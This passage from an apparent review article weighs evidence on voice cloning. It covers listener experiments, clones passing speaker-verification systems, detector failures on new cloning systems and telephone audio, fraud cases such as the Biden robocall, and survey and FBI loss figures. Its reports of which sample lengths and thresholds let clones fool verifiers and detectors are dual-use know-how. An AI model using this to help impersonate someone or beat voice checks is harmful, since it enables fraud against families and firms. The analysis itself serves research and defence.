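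$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

*H* is the share of real voices that a listener labels human, and *F* is the share of clones they label human. The function *z* turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A listener who cannot tell clones from people has a d′ of 0, however suspicious or trusting they are. Lavan and colleagues measured a d′ of 0.10 when listeners heard only clones and real voices, and 0.13 when they heard all three kinds of voice. The first is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and the second is just distinguishable.

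The average answers in the study by Barrington and colleagues give *z*(0.674) − *z*(0.392), or about 0.72. This estimate is rough because it uses group averages, but the gap between this study and the one by Lavan and colleagues is large. Listeners had some ability to pick out clones in the first and almost none in the second.

### Sample length and the gap between the studies

Four minutes of speech may make a better clone than one minute, but these two studies can't show it, because they also differed in speakers, audio and task.

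Cleaning the audio probably mattered a good deal. Lavan and colleagues removed background noise, breaths and silences from both the real recordings and the clones, and avoided human recordings with reading mistakes. They also regenerated clones with audible faults, reasoning that a deceiver would discard bad attempts too. But cleaning also removes some of the evidence that a real person is speaking. In the experiment by Barrington and colleagues, all the listeners classified six recordings correctly. All six were real and contained background noise, mouth clicks and "ums".

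The speakers in VCTK were between 18 and 33 and read sentences aloud, while the speakers in the American recordings were between 18 and 75 and answered some questions in their own words. Lavan's listeners had also rated every voice at least once before classifying it.

Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned TorToise, an open model, on at least an hour of speech from each of four television newsreaders and tested the clones on 30 listeners (*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*). López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025) gave ElevenLabs one to two minutes of speech from each of 40 audiobook readers and celebrities and tested the clones on 28 native Spanish speakers (*Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*).

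| Test | Speech behind each clone | Clones called synthetic | Real voices called real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | About 1 minute | 61% | 67% |
| López-Jareño and colleagues, Spanish audiobooks | 1–2 minutes | 51% | 63% |
| López-Jareño and colleagues, Spanish interviews | 1–2 minutes | 71% | 78% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real people | About 4 minutes | 42% | 62% |
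| Lavan and colleagues, all three kinds of voice | About 4 minutes | 30% | 72% |
| Gohsen and colleagues | At least 1 hour | 63% | 70% |

How often listeners spotted a clone did not track the length of the sample. They spotted the newsreaders' clones, made from an hour of speech, about as often as the clones made from a minute. The two Spanish rows have the same cloning service, sample length and listeners, but differ by 20 points because one set of clips came from audiobooks and the other from interviews. Differences of that size would hide any ordinary effect of sample length.

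Isolating the effect of sample length would require cloning the same people from samples of several lengths, which none of these teams did. They also never used samples shorter than a minute. The closest to such a test are the listener ratings that Kumar and colleagues collected for samples of 2 to 8 seconds, but those listeners rated how much the clone sounded like the speaker, not whether the speaker was real. These experiments show that a minute of clean speech is often enough to convince a stranger, but not whether five seconds would be.

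### How long the listener listens

Barrington and colleagues played listeners clips that lasted from under a second to almost 53 seconds, with an average of 5.4 seconds. Listeners who were trying to tell real voices from synthetic ones did better on longer clips, an effect separate from that of the length of the sample used to make the clone.

In the identity study, people answered "same person" more often when the pairs of recordings were longer. The analysis pooled genuine pairs with pairs that included a clone, so the extra seconds may have helped people recognise real speakers, made the clones more convincing, or both.

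Part of the benefit of longer clips may come from what people say in them. Speakers usually talked for longer when they answered questions freely than when they read a sentence. The team tried to separate the effects of length and speaking style in a follow-up with 25 new clips and 30 new listeners. Median accuracy was 56.7% for read sentences, 76.7% for free answers and 83.3% for clips in which the speaker read a question aloud and then answered it. When the team analysed length and style together, neither effect was significant, because free answers were still longer than readings. The follow-up is the better guide on style because the article's text and regression table for the main study contradict each other.

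López-Jareño and colleagues kept nearly all their Spanish clips close to ten seconds long, and listeners were still better at spotting clones of interviews than clones of audiobooks. Unplanned speech is full of hesitations and half-finished words, which are hard for cloning systems to reproduce. These systems also work from text, so a clone of a spontaneous answer is in effect a reading of its transcript.

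Barrington and colleagues suggest that people who are suspicious of a call should keep the caller talking, for example by asking open-ended questions. The advice is sensible, but their listeners heard recordings and could not ask anything, so it is still untested in conversation.

### Doubt about real voices

Most of this evidence comes from one company's clones. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) tested 138 speech systems with an online game that collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people. Players recognised 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services, close to the rate Barrington and colleagues found. They recognised 65.9% of the fakes from systems that generate audio codes in sequence, as VALL-E does, and 75.4% of those from older designs such as Tacotron 2.

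A meta-analysis cited in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) found similarly low average accuracy on fake audio, 62%, though it drew on only eight results and had a wide margin of error. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) confirmed in a preregistered experiment that people still do better than guessing (*Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*).

Müller and Choong compared their 2026 results with those from 2021, when players of the same game faced 13 systems. Accuracy on fakes hardly changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. They conclude that people have become more distrustful of genuine recordings. Experiments by Lavan and colleagues suggest another explanation, because listeners labelled the same human recordings real far less often when they heard them among good clones. The fakes in the 2026 game were better,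 and that alone could have made real speech seem doubtful, even if people's general level of trust had not changed.

Practice helps only a little. Players were right 67.0% of the time in their first five rounds and 71.0% after the fifteenth. This may overstate the gain, because most players had left by then and those who stayed may have been better to begin with. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, a brief training session changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not make the listeners better at identifying them. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) likewise concludes that teaching people a few cues can reduce their uncertainty without closing the gap.

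Age made no clear difference in the two largest experiments. Barrington and colleagues found no effect among listeners aged 18 to 77, and Müller and Choong found no trend between 18 and 49. However, Lavan and colleagues cite earlier work in which older adults were less sensitive to synthetic speech.

### Listeners who know the speaker

Almost all of these listeners judged strangers' voices. Someone who clones a voice to deceive a family plays it to people who have known the speaker for years. Lavan and colleagues argue that such people may be harder to fool because they have a detailed and robust memory of the voice.

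López-Jareño and colleagues tested a weak version of the idea. For each clip from a Spanish celebrity interview, listeners said whether they knew the voice. Their accuracy was 76.7% for voices they knew and 73.9% for voices they did not, and the difference was not significant. With 28 listeners and ten celebrities, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from familiarity. An earlier survey of 200 people, which the team cites, found a much larger benefit, with about 80% accuracy for familiar voices and 50% for unfamiliar ones.

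Gohsen and colleagues describe another earlier experiment that points the opposite way. People heard a clone of a university professor they knew and identified it correctly only 37% of the time. Listeners chose from five answers, including "no idea", so the 37% isn't directly comparable with the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* (2025), Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of adult friends. Forty-seven of the friends and 47 strangers rated how trustworthy, attractive, competent and dominant the recordings and clones sounded. Strangers tended to rate the clones higher than the recordings. People who knew the speaker rated the clones about the same as the recordings, or lower, for trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence.

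Friends therefore seem to hear something in a clone that strangers miss. The ratings don't show whether friends would take the clone for a machine, and someone who notices that a friend sounds slightly off may blame a cold or a poor connection.

*Synthetic celebs fabricated family protecting against a new breed of cybercrime*, from the Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), a British research body, reports that listeners judging a celebrity's voice relied on their opinion of the person as well as on the sound. CREST planned to test family and friends next. People feel more strongly about a daughter than about a celebrity, and it is hard to predict whether that would make them more alert to a clone or more eager to believe it.

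### A real call

Barrington and colleagues point out that their listeners gave the voices their full attention, and that people in everyday life may be less attentive and easier to fool. Of their two studies, the one about identity is closer to a real fraudulent call, because its listeners had no reason to suspect a machine. But they heard a genuine clip of the speaker right beside the clone, whereas someone on the phone can only compare the voice with a memory.

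Telling a clone from a human isn't easy even when listeners can compare the two directly. PsyPost's *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments* describes an experiment in which listeners heard a clone and a human say the same sentence and picked out the human 70.4% of the time.

Gohsen and colleagues tried to reproduce distraction by having people watch digits change on a screen every 0.8 seconds while listening, and press a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. Their accuracy was 66%, against 68% when they only listened, and the difference was not significant. But the distraction was mild, because only 11 of the 30 listeners found the task harder with the digits. It also differs from the fear of a parent who believes that a child is in hospital. With 30 listeners, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

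None of these teams played the audio through a telephone line, which carries a narrower range of frequencies than their recordings did. Gohsen's listeners took dull, muffled or distorted voices for fakes, and a poor line makes everyone sound like that. A poor line could therefore hide a clone's faults and also make real callers seem suspicious.

In most of these experiments about half the voices were synthetic, but nearly all the calls that people get from family are genuine, so a suspicious listener would also doubt many real relatives. Suppose, for illustration, that one call in a hundred is a clone and that the person answering performs like the average listener in the study by Barrington and colleagues. Out of 1,000 calls, that person would doubt six of the ten clones and 323 of the 990 genuine calls. If they hung up at every doubt, they would cut off real relatives more than fifty times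 for each clone they caught.

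## Tests of clones against voice-recognition systems

Some banks and government agencies use speaker verification to check that callers are who they claim to be. Researchers have mostly tested clones against this software with bank fraud in mind. The results also matter for consent checks, because a cloning service can use the same software to compare a spoken statement of consent with the sample of the voice to be cloned. If the software mistakes clones for the people they copy, a match is weaker evidence that the person agreed.

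### Twenty minutes of speech and a strict threshold

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, tested clones against a demanding verifier. They selected 50 Mandarin speakers, half of them women, from a public collection of recordings and trained three open cloning systems on 20 minutes of each person's speech. Two were text-to-speech systems, and the third did voice conversion, which reproduces one person's recorded words in another person's voice. Each system then produced 20 minutes of speech in every voice.

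The team trained the verifier, an ECAPA-TDNN model, on more than a million recordings and set its threshold so that it accepted 0.01% of ordinary impostors. It accepted 56.2% of the clones from one text-to-speech system, 82.7% of those from the other and 43.1% of the voice conversions.

The average similarity scores were 0.598, 0.679 and 0.558, in the same order. Hong and colleagues put the usual range for two genuine recordings of one person at 0.6 to 0.8. The threshold for accepting a clone was roughly 0.58 if the scores spread evenly around their averages, because a system whose clones averaged about 0.58 would get half of them accepted. Near that threshold, about three more clones in every hundred passed for each extra 0.01 of average similarity.

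The abstract claims more than the experiment supports. It refers to cloning models trained on "very small samples", but each clone in the test was made from 20 minutes of speech. According to the team's table, one of the three systems needs only 30 seconds to two minutes. The abstract also refers to commercial verifiers, but the one described is a research model that the team trained. The results are good evidence that clones made from a long recording can pass a strict verifier, but the experiment did not test clones made from seconds of speech.

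### A few seconds of speech and looser thresholds

Clones made from short clips have also passed less strict verifiers. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) needed working clones as a baseline for *De-AntiFake*, a study of protective perturbations. They took five sentences from each of 25 audiobook readers and used each sentence alone to clone the reader's voice with six zero-shot systems, making 750 clones. At least one of two verifiers accepted 739 of them.

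According to the paper's appendix, the shortest sentences lasted 2–4 seconds and the longest 10–15 seconds. The team kept the software's default threshold of 0.25 for one verifier. The other had no default, so they chose 0.697, the threshold at its equal error rate. On this material, the equal error rate was 1.8% for the first verifier and 1.6% for the second. The second would therefore have let through about 16 ordinary impostors in every thousand, 160 times as many as the verifier Hong and colleagues used.

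That difference could explain most of the gap between the 98.5% of clones accepted in one study and the 43% to 83% accepted in the other. The verifier with the 0.25 threshold is also an ECAPA-TDNN model. Two models of the same design can score on different scales, but Hong and colleagues' three average scores are all more than twice 0.25, so most of their clones would probably have passed that verifier. Fan and colleagues also counted a clone as a success if it passed either verifier, which is easier than passing a particular one.

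Their figure shows that 2 to 15 seconds of audio is usually enough to make a clone that passes a lenient check. It does not show how many of those clones would have passed at 0.01%.

### Why strangers are a poor stand-in for clones

A false acceptance rate of 0.01% covers only people speaking in their own voices. Write *s* for the similarity score and τ for the threshold. The false acceptance rate and the acceptance rate for clones are then two different probabilities:

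$$\text{FAR}(\tau)=P(s\ge\tau\mid\text{a different person}),\qquad A(\tau)=P(s\ge\tau\mid\text{a clone})$$

The rate at which a voice-recognition system mistakes one person for another can't be used to calculate how often it will accept cloned voices. Mistakes between people depend on how alike their voices happen to be, and most people's voices are not very alike. Whether the system accepts a clone depends on how well a machine copies the voice, which cloning engineers work to improve.

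Cloning systems often use the same methods as verifiers and are judged by the same measure. Jia and colleagues, for example, built their clones from the kind of numbers that a verifier compares. Developers also use similarity scores to decide what to release, as Saygili and colleagues do with fine-tuned voices.

A higher threshold would not solve the problem. If the scores that Hong and colleagues measured follow a bell curve, a verifier would need a threshold of about 0.85 to refuse 95% of the clones from the most successful system. That is above their usual range for genuine pairs, so the verifier would also refuse most genuine speakers.

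### Acceptance and sample length

In *Hello, It's Me*, Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues (2021) varied the size of the voice sample and counted how many clones a verifier accepted. They cloned 90 speakers from 1 to 40 recordings each, using a public version of the system by Jia and colleagues and an early voice converter. They then tested 13,000 clones on each of two verifiers, the open Resemblyzer and Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

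The voice-recognition systems rarely accepted text-to-speech clones made from fewer than five recordings of a person. Acceptance rose with more recordings and levelled off by about ten, which amounted to 30 to 120 seconds of speech. The voice converter mostly failed regardless of the number of recordings.

With ten recordings per person, Resemblyzer accepted every text-to-speech clone of the audiobook readers and 50.5% of the clones of speakers from the VCTK corpus. Wenger and colleagues suspect that it did so badly on the audiobook readers because it was trained with the same objective as the cloner's speaker encoder. Azure accepted 21.5% of the audiobook readers' clones and 29.5% of the VCTK speakers' clones. Its results varied widely between people, and for 62.5% of the speakers it accepted at least one of ten clones. A low acceptance rate per attempt therefore gives much less protection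 when a system allows many attempts.

The study also reports results by speaker, which the length experiments do not. Resemblyzer accepted all the clones of native English speakers in one international collection but only 65% of the clones of non-native speakers. Azure accepted clones of women more often than clones of men. When the team added noise to the samples before cloning, neither verifier accepted any of the clones. Even the mildest noise was only 4 decibels quieter than the voice, so this result is little evidence of how well a clone made from an ordinary home recording would do.

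Acceptance rates depend on whether cloning or verification has improved more recently, so these numbers are specific to the systems tested. In the same paper, clones from an older kind of software had passed an older generation of verifiers at least 90% of the time, but Azure accepted at most 11.1% of them and Resemblyzer accepted none. The amount of speech beyond which more stopped helping may also have changed, because current systems produce a closer likeness from a single clip.

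*When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough* (2025) makes a more recent but much cruder comparison of clones made from one sentence, from 16 sentences and from all of a speaker's recordings. Every clone scored above 0.70 on another verifier, so one sentence did as well as the whole collection at that threshold. The researchers used the score only to check the quality of their clones and did not give a false-acceptance rate for 0.70.

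| Test | Speech behind each clone | Threshold | Clones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenger and colleagues, Resemblyzer | 30–120 s | Equal error rate | 50.5% and 100% |
| Wenger and colleagues, Azure | 30–120 s | Microsoft's own | 29.5% and 21.5% |
| Fan and colleagues | 2–15 s | One default, one at the equal error rate | 98.5% passed at least one |
| Hong and colleagues | 20 min | 0.01% of ordinary impostors | 43.1% to 82.7% |

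The table has no row that combines a current system, a few seconds of speech and a strict threshold, which is the combination that matters most for consent checks. The length experiments can't fill this gap because they used other embedding models, whose scales don't match the verifiers'. In those experiments, doubling the sample raised similarity by roughly 0.04 to 0.07. A gain of that size could change the result only for clones that score near the threshold, so the effect of sample length depends on where the verifier's operator has set it.

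### Detectors and unfamiliar cloning systems

A service can add an anti-spoofing detector as a second defence. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026) describes a system in which a detector screens each recording before three verifiers check the speaker's identity.

Hong and colleagues trained a detector on genuine speech and on clones from their three systems, then tested it on ten people whose speech was not in the training data. Its equal error rate was 0.83%. When they tested it on speech collected from eight newer text-to-speech systems not used in training, the rate rose to 24.84%. The second test had only 157 real clips and 169 synthetic ones, so the true rate could easily be several points higher or lower, but a gap of 24 points is far too large to be chance. Many of the synthetic clips came from systems that the public could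 hear only in demonstrations, and developers tend to pick good clips for those.

Other changes did much less harm. The detector was trained on Mandarin, but its error rates on two English test sets from 2021 were only 3.48% and 4.59%. Background noise 10 decibels below the speech raised the error rate to 16.24%, and training on artificially distorted recordings brought it back down to 2.55%. The new cloning systems were the only problem the team could not readily fix.

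How well the two defences work together depends heavily on the detector's error rate. The verifier accepted 82.7% of one system's clones. If the detector's errors were independent of the verifier's, fewer than one in a hundred of that system's clones would get past both at a detector error rate of 0.83%. At 24.84%, about one in five would, and the detector would also reject a quarter of the genuine speakers.

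Jin and colleagues found the same weakness across many more systems when they ran nine detectors on real recordings and on clones from the 18 models in RVCBench. The median equal error rate across detectors was 0.67% for OZSpeech, 5% for XTTS-v2, 12.33% for F5-TTS, 34% for CosyVoice and 41.33% for Qwen3-TTS. A rate of 50% is no better than chance. The detectors' error rates for Qwen3-TTS varied, with the middle half between 28.67% and 46%, so picking a better detector from the nine would have helped only a little.

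Most of the public detectors in these tests were trained on older clones. Sharma and Wang (2026), in *VoxENES 2026*, tested eight of them, without further training, on English and Spanish speech from ten recent systems. The best had an equal error rate of 28.98%. Four had rates between 47% and 58% (the paper's text says five, but its table shows four). A rate above 50% means a detector tended to score synthetic speech as more genuine than real speech.

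A newer detector did far better on a different test. In *Teffic-Audio* (2026), the Amphion Team reports an equal error rate of 1.454% across 14 public test sets, the lowest of any public system on the test's leaderboard. The detector's design is fairly ordinary, and the team credits its training for the result. They used 14 collections containing about 4.6 million synthetic clips, gave each cloning system equal weight so that the largest collections didn't dominate, and distorted many clips to imitate noise, compression and dropped audio.

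This result is consistent with the poor ones. Eight of the collections the team trained on also supplied test sets, although the training and test clips were separate. The test sets date from 2019 to 2024, while the text-to-speech systems Sharma and Wang used were all released or updated in 2025. *Speech DF Arena* (2025), which introduced the leaderboard, found that many detectors do well on some collections but poorly on unseen ones. *Teffic-Audio* is good evidence that broad training helps a great deal with systems up to 2024. Its makers would need to test it on this year's cloning systems to show how long that advantage lasts.

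### Detectors on the telephone

Telephone networks remove high frequencies and compress the rest, which can erase the traces that a detector relies on. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) trained simple detectors on uncompressed speech and tested them on compressed speech. The equal error rate of a detector using 36 measurements of the voice rose from 9.5% to 23.5%. A second detector used only the four measurements that differed most between real and synthetic speech in an initial screening, and its rate rose from 17.0% to 22.9%. The second detector's rate rose less mainly because it started higher, and the two performed about equally poorly on compressed speech.

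A bad channel can also lead a detector to label real speech as fake. Baroudi and colleagues ran an off-the-shelf detector, trained on studio-quality recordings released in 2019, on air-traffic-control radio. It flagged 99% of the genuine transmissions as fake, a higher share than for any system's clones. On the other three kinds of speech, it flagged 86% to 91% of the clones from XTTS-v2, an older system. Qwen3-TTS was tested on all four kinds of speech in both ways of using the system, and the detector flagged its clones more often than real recordings in only one of those eight cases.

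Simulated channels can also mislead researchers. Sharma and Wang altered only the synthetic clips in their tests and left the real ones clean. MP3 compression raised the best detector's error rate from 26.7% to 48.4%, cutting the audio to telephone bandwidth raised it only to 29.5%, and adding white noise lowered it to 17.4%. The detector may have done better with white noise because only the fakes were noisy, and the telephone test did not measure how it would handle calls in which real and synthetic voices pass through the same line.

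The most realistic test comes from Microsoft. In *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025) had 80 volunteers around the world phone call-centre agents and act out honest and fraudulent calls, using ten speech generators of their own choosing. The calls produced 2,263 stretches of conversation, 1,120 of them containing synthetic speech, and the team kept all of them out of training. They set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of genuine speech and counted how many fakes it caught.

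Detectors trained only on the clean clips that most researchers use did much worse on these calls than on laboratory tests. Adding clones sent through real phone calls, along with other altered speech, to the training data helped more than using a larger model. The best all-round detector caught 88.2% of the fakes fed directly into a call and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker. A model about a ninetieth of its size, trained on the same data, caught 89.4% of the fakes fed in directly.

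These figures are encouraging, but the training data included clones from several popular commercial services. If the volunteers chose some of the same services, part of the success came from familiar systems. The study also shows that an equal error rate can make a detector look better than it would be in use. On a mixture of laboratory test sets, the best detector's equal error rate was 4.8%, but it missed 15.3% of the fakes when the team limited false alarms to 1%. An operator who must avoid rejecting many genuine callers has to work with a limit like that.

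A public comparison of detectors on phone audio is under way. Podonos, which runs a benchmark for detectors, has put the same 4,524 clips through simulated landline, mobile and internet calls. Nobody had published results on those versions by November 2026, according to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a report from a company that sells detectors.

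## Fraud cases and surveys

Public accounts of real voice-cloning frauds seldom give the length of the recording used to make the clone. They include more detail about the tools, the cost and the harm. Often only the fraudster and the cloning service know how much speech was used, whereas researchers who test clones know the amount for each one.

### The Biden robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received an automated call in President Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. The fullest account is the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the US telephone regulator, which fined a political consultant, Steve Kramer, $6 million. Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance on a Saturday morning and 76 minutes later received the first recordings, made with ElevenLabs software. Kramer's father paid $150 for the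 work. By the next evening a calling firm had placed 9,581 calls, and the caller ID falsely showed the number of a Democrat campaigning for Biden.

The acquaintance was Paul Carpenter, a magician. He said in NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024) that the fake took less than 20 minutes to make and cost him $1. That speed suggests he used an instant clone. ElevenLabs closed his account within days of the first news reports.

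Neither the FCC's account of how Carpenter made the recording nor the NBC report gives the length of the sample he used. He had no need to use a short one, because decades of Biden's speeches were public. Carpenter also told NBC that he had earlier imitated Senator Lindsey Graham for Kramer, apparently for automated opinion polls. Kramer sent him a sample of the senator's voice, also of unreported length.

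Investigators could count the calls but not the voters who stayed home because of them, so the harm is hard to measure. Kramer testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI, and a jury acquitted him of all 22 criminal charges (Ramer, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, 2025). He said he would not pay the fine, and the telephone company that carried the calls settled for $1 million. In a separate lawsuit, a federal judge ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of three people, according to the news service The Center Square.

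### Executives, lawyers and a daughter

The largest case became public in November 2026. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men with using AI to imitate chief executives and lawyers and taking more than $129 million from companies between July 2024 and February 2026, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). The supposed chief executive asked an employee for help with a confidential deal, then referred them to supposed lawyers at a large international firm, who told them where to wire the money. The named losses include $11.6 million from a British financial technology company and $4.8 million from a hospital system in Missouri. The three men are awaiting extradition, and no court has tested the charges.

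Prosecutors have not named the tools or explained how the imitation worked, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), which summarises their press release. In the release, they say that one defendant kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", with lines meant to stop employees from discussing the calls with colleagues. It is therefore hard to tell how much the cloned voices contributed and how much the story did. An employee who had never spoken to the lawyer could not have noticed a poor likeness, so the lawyer's voice only had to sound human.

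Families have also reported fake kidnapping calls. *Beware the Artificial Impostor* (2023), from the security software company McAfee, describes one in which the caller demanded a ransom and the mother heard a voice she took for her daughter's. She said it was "completely her voice". The report's only evidence that software produced the voice is that she recognized it, and the report doesn't identify a tool or source recording. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, describes another such call.

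The same report reprints comments from the website of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. One man had two frightening calls from a supposed grandchild. The caller claimed to have spoken two weeks earlier to a grandmother who had been dead for years. Other commenters said the voice sounded just like their relative. None of them explained how they knew the voice was synthetic.

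These accounts show that people use cloned voices to deceive, and the robocall shows that a cheap commercial service was good enough for this. The accounts can't show how often it happens, because a case becomes public only if someone notices the fraud and talks about it. The tool behind the robocall became known because Carpenter came forward and Pindrop, a voice-security company that the FCC cites, traced the audio to ElevenLabs. A case could be evidence of how little audio cloning needs if the fraudster clearly had only a short clip, but none of these accounts includes that detail.

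### Where "three seconds" comes from

The three-second figure entered public debate in 2023 from two sources, one of which was research. Moran (2026), in *The phone call that sounds exactly like your grandchild*, credits researchers who cloned a voice from a three-second sample in 2023, a description that fits Microsoft's VALL-E. VALL-E's developers scored the clones for likeness and intelligibility but did not test whether the clones would deceive a relative on the phone. Cloning from three seconds was not a sudden breakthrough, since the system that Jia and colleagues built in 2018 already worked from about five seconds.

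The other source was McAfee's report, published that May. McAfee staff used a free online tool to clone one colleague's voice from three to four seconds of speech, and called the result an "estimated 85%" match. They graded clones by ear, rating less than 60% likeness as low, 60% to 85% as medium and 85% or more as high. They also considered whether the pacing and breathing sounded natural.

The 85% is therefore a few employees' opinion of one colleague's clone, and it falls on the boundary between two of their grades. It does not mean that the clone would fool 85% of listeners or that it had a speaker similarity of 0.85. According to the report, paying for the tool and recording 100 prompts gave a better clone, and unusual voices were harder to copy.

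These details disappeared as the claim spread. McAfee's announcement, as published in MarTech Series' *Artificial Intelligence Voice Scams on the Rise*, shortened "three to four seconds" to "just three seconds". Entrepreneur magazine turned the staff's estimate into a general claim that criminals can clone someone's voice with "85% accuracy". The headline of Technology Decisions' *Cybercriminals can steal your voice in three seconds* (2023) reads as though the theft takes three seconds.

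Three years later, CaraComp's *AI Voice Cloning Fraud* (2026), an article by a company that sells face recognition, repeated the figure, saying that "the research behind this story" found an 85% match from three seconds. The story is the $129 million case, for which neither ABC News nor Bot Mutiny gives a length of audio. Saleem (2026), in *AI Voice Cloning Scams Are Now Draining As Much As $635,000*, puts the sample at five seconds.

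Many current systems accept three seconds of speech, but the evidence on the quality of the resulting clones comes from the length experiments, and repeating the McAfee figure doesn't add to that evidence.

### Asking people whether it happened to them

McAfee also commissioned an online survey from the research company MSI-ACI, which emailed invitations in April 2023. In total, 7,054 adults in seven countries completed it, about 1,000 in each. Ten percent said an AI voice scam had happened to them, and 15% said one had happened to someone they knew.

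| Country | Happened to them | Happened to someone they know |
|---|---|---|
| India | 20% | 27% |
| United States | 14% | 18% |
| United Kingdom | 8% | 16% |
| All seven countries | 10% | 15% |

The report says that 77% of victims lost money and 7% lost between $5,000 and $15,000. These percentages are based on few people, since the 10% of respondents who said they had encountered the scam number about 700, and the 14% of Americans who said so number about 140. International Business Times' *3 Seconds Of Audio Is All Generative AI Needs* applied the 77% to everyone surveyed, which would mean that over 5,000 respondents had lost money to a scam that only about 700 said they had encountered.

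The American answers are hard to believe when scaled up to the whole country. The United States has roughly 260 million adults, so 14% would be about 36 million people. If "victims" means everyone who was targeted, as Entrepreneur took it, and the 77% holds for Americans, about 28 million would have lost money to cloned voices by April 2023. In 2025, the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in any role. Most fraud victims never report it, but underreporting would have to be extreme to explain a more than thousandfold gap.

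More likely, respondents were guessing. Victims seldom learn whether a voice was synthetic, because there is usually no recording to examine. In the experiment by Barrington and colleagues, listeners who were watching for fakes still labelled about a third of the genuine voices as AI. Someone who had received a call from a human impostor could easily remember it as a clone after reading about cloning. Surveys also miss some clones, because people who believed a good clone was real would have nothing to report.

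McAfee, which sponsored the survey, sells protection against online fraud, and its report recommends identity monitoring services to readers. The company therefore had little reason to ask how respondents knew that the voice was artificial, though this does not make their answers false. Before the survey, 36% of respondents had never heard of AI voice scams.

### Official figures

The FBI published losses to AI-related crime for the first time in April 2026, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The FBI report puts 2025 losses at $893 million. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* explains that the total comes from complaints that "contained references" to AI, so it depends largely on what complainants noticed or suspected. The total also combines losses from cloned voices with losses from fake profiles, identity documents and videos.

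The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) lists total losses by type of crime. The AI-related share of each type comes from iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* and SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*.

| Type of crime, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses linked to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
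| Business email compromise | $3 billion | Over $30 million | 1% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |
| All internet crime | Nearly $21 billion | $893 million | 4% |

Business email compromise means tricking a company's staff into paying a fraudster, typically through messages that seem to come from a manager or supplier. The AI figure for this crime covers both AI-written emails and cloned voices. Government impersonation cost another $797.9 million. IC3's list of the ten costliest crimes has no entry for cloned voices.

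The closest figure to a separate count of voice-cloning fraud is for the "distress scam", in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble. SecureWorld reports that these scams caused losses of just over $5 million in 2025, which may include calls made by human actors. Even if every call used a clone, this scam, which dominates public warnings, would account for less than 1% of the losses linked to AI.

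The FBI says that its AI figures may be too low. The small AI share of investment fraud could mean that most victims failed to recognise the technology, as iTnews infers, or that most of those frauds didn't use AI. The $129 million case is better evidence of undercounting. The alleged scheme took an average of about $77 million a year over 20 months, more than double the AI-related losses to business email compromise in the FBI's count for 2025. The comparison is loose because some of the victims were outside the United States and the FBI may have counted others in a different category.

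Older people do not seem to bear a much larger share of AI-related losses than of internet crime losses overall. AARP, the American organisation for people over 50, puts their AI-related losses at $352 million, which is 39% of the total. Going by the totals in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, older people's share of all internet crime losses was about 37%.

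According to AARP, the FTC's figure for investment scams in 2025 was $7.9 billion, the agency's largest category of loss. The FTC's impostor scam category covers impersonation by any means, so it counts human actors, text messages and cloned voices alike. Americans reported losing $2.6 billion to impostor scams in 2022, the year before McAfee says it first saw criminals using cloned voices to impersonate relatives.

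Some family impersonation scams of that period used no audio. McAfee cites a British one on WhatsApp that took £1.5 million in four months, and an Australian one by text message that cost victims an average of $5,742 in 2022. If a typed "Hi Mom" can bring in that much, a fraudster who clones a voice may not need a close likeness. McAfee also suggests that a near-perfect match may be unnecessary, because people tend to believe a speaker who claims to be someone they love.

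## What cloning services require, and what audits found

The fake Biden robocall was made with a commercial voice-cloning service. Consent checks on such services range from a tick-box to a live reading. Since 2024, three groups of outside testers have tried these checks and found most of them weak.

### Sample lengths and consent checks

PatientDesk AI and ElevenLabs each sell both kinds of clone. Speechify, a text-to-speech company, offers instant clones on its website and through an API, which lets other companies' software use the service. The table lists these products in order of the shortest sample they ask for. Most of the details come from the companies' own documents: the Alania-2 report by Saygili and colleagues, ElevenLabs' *Clone your voice in every language, in minutes* and Speechify's *Voice Cloning API*. The details for Speechify's website come from tests described in the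 Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), in which the group asks regulators to investigate the company.

| Product | Clone | Audio asked for | Consent check | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
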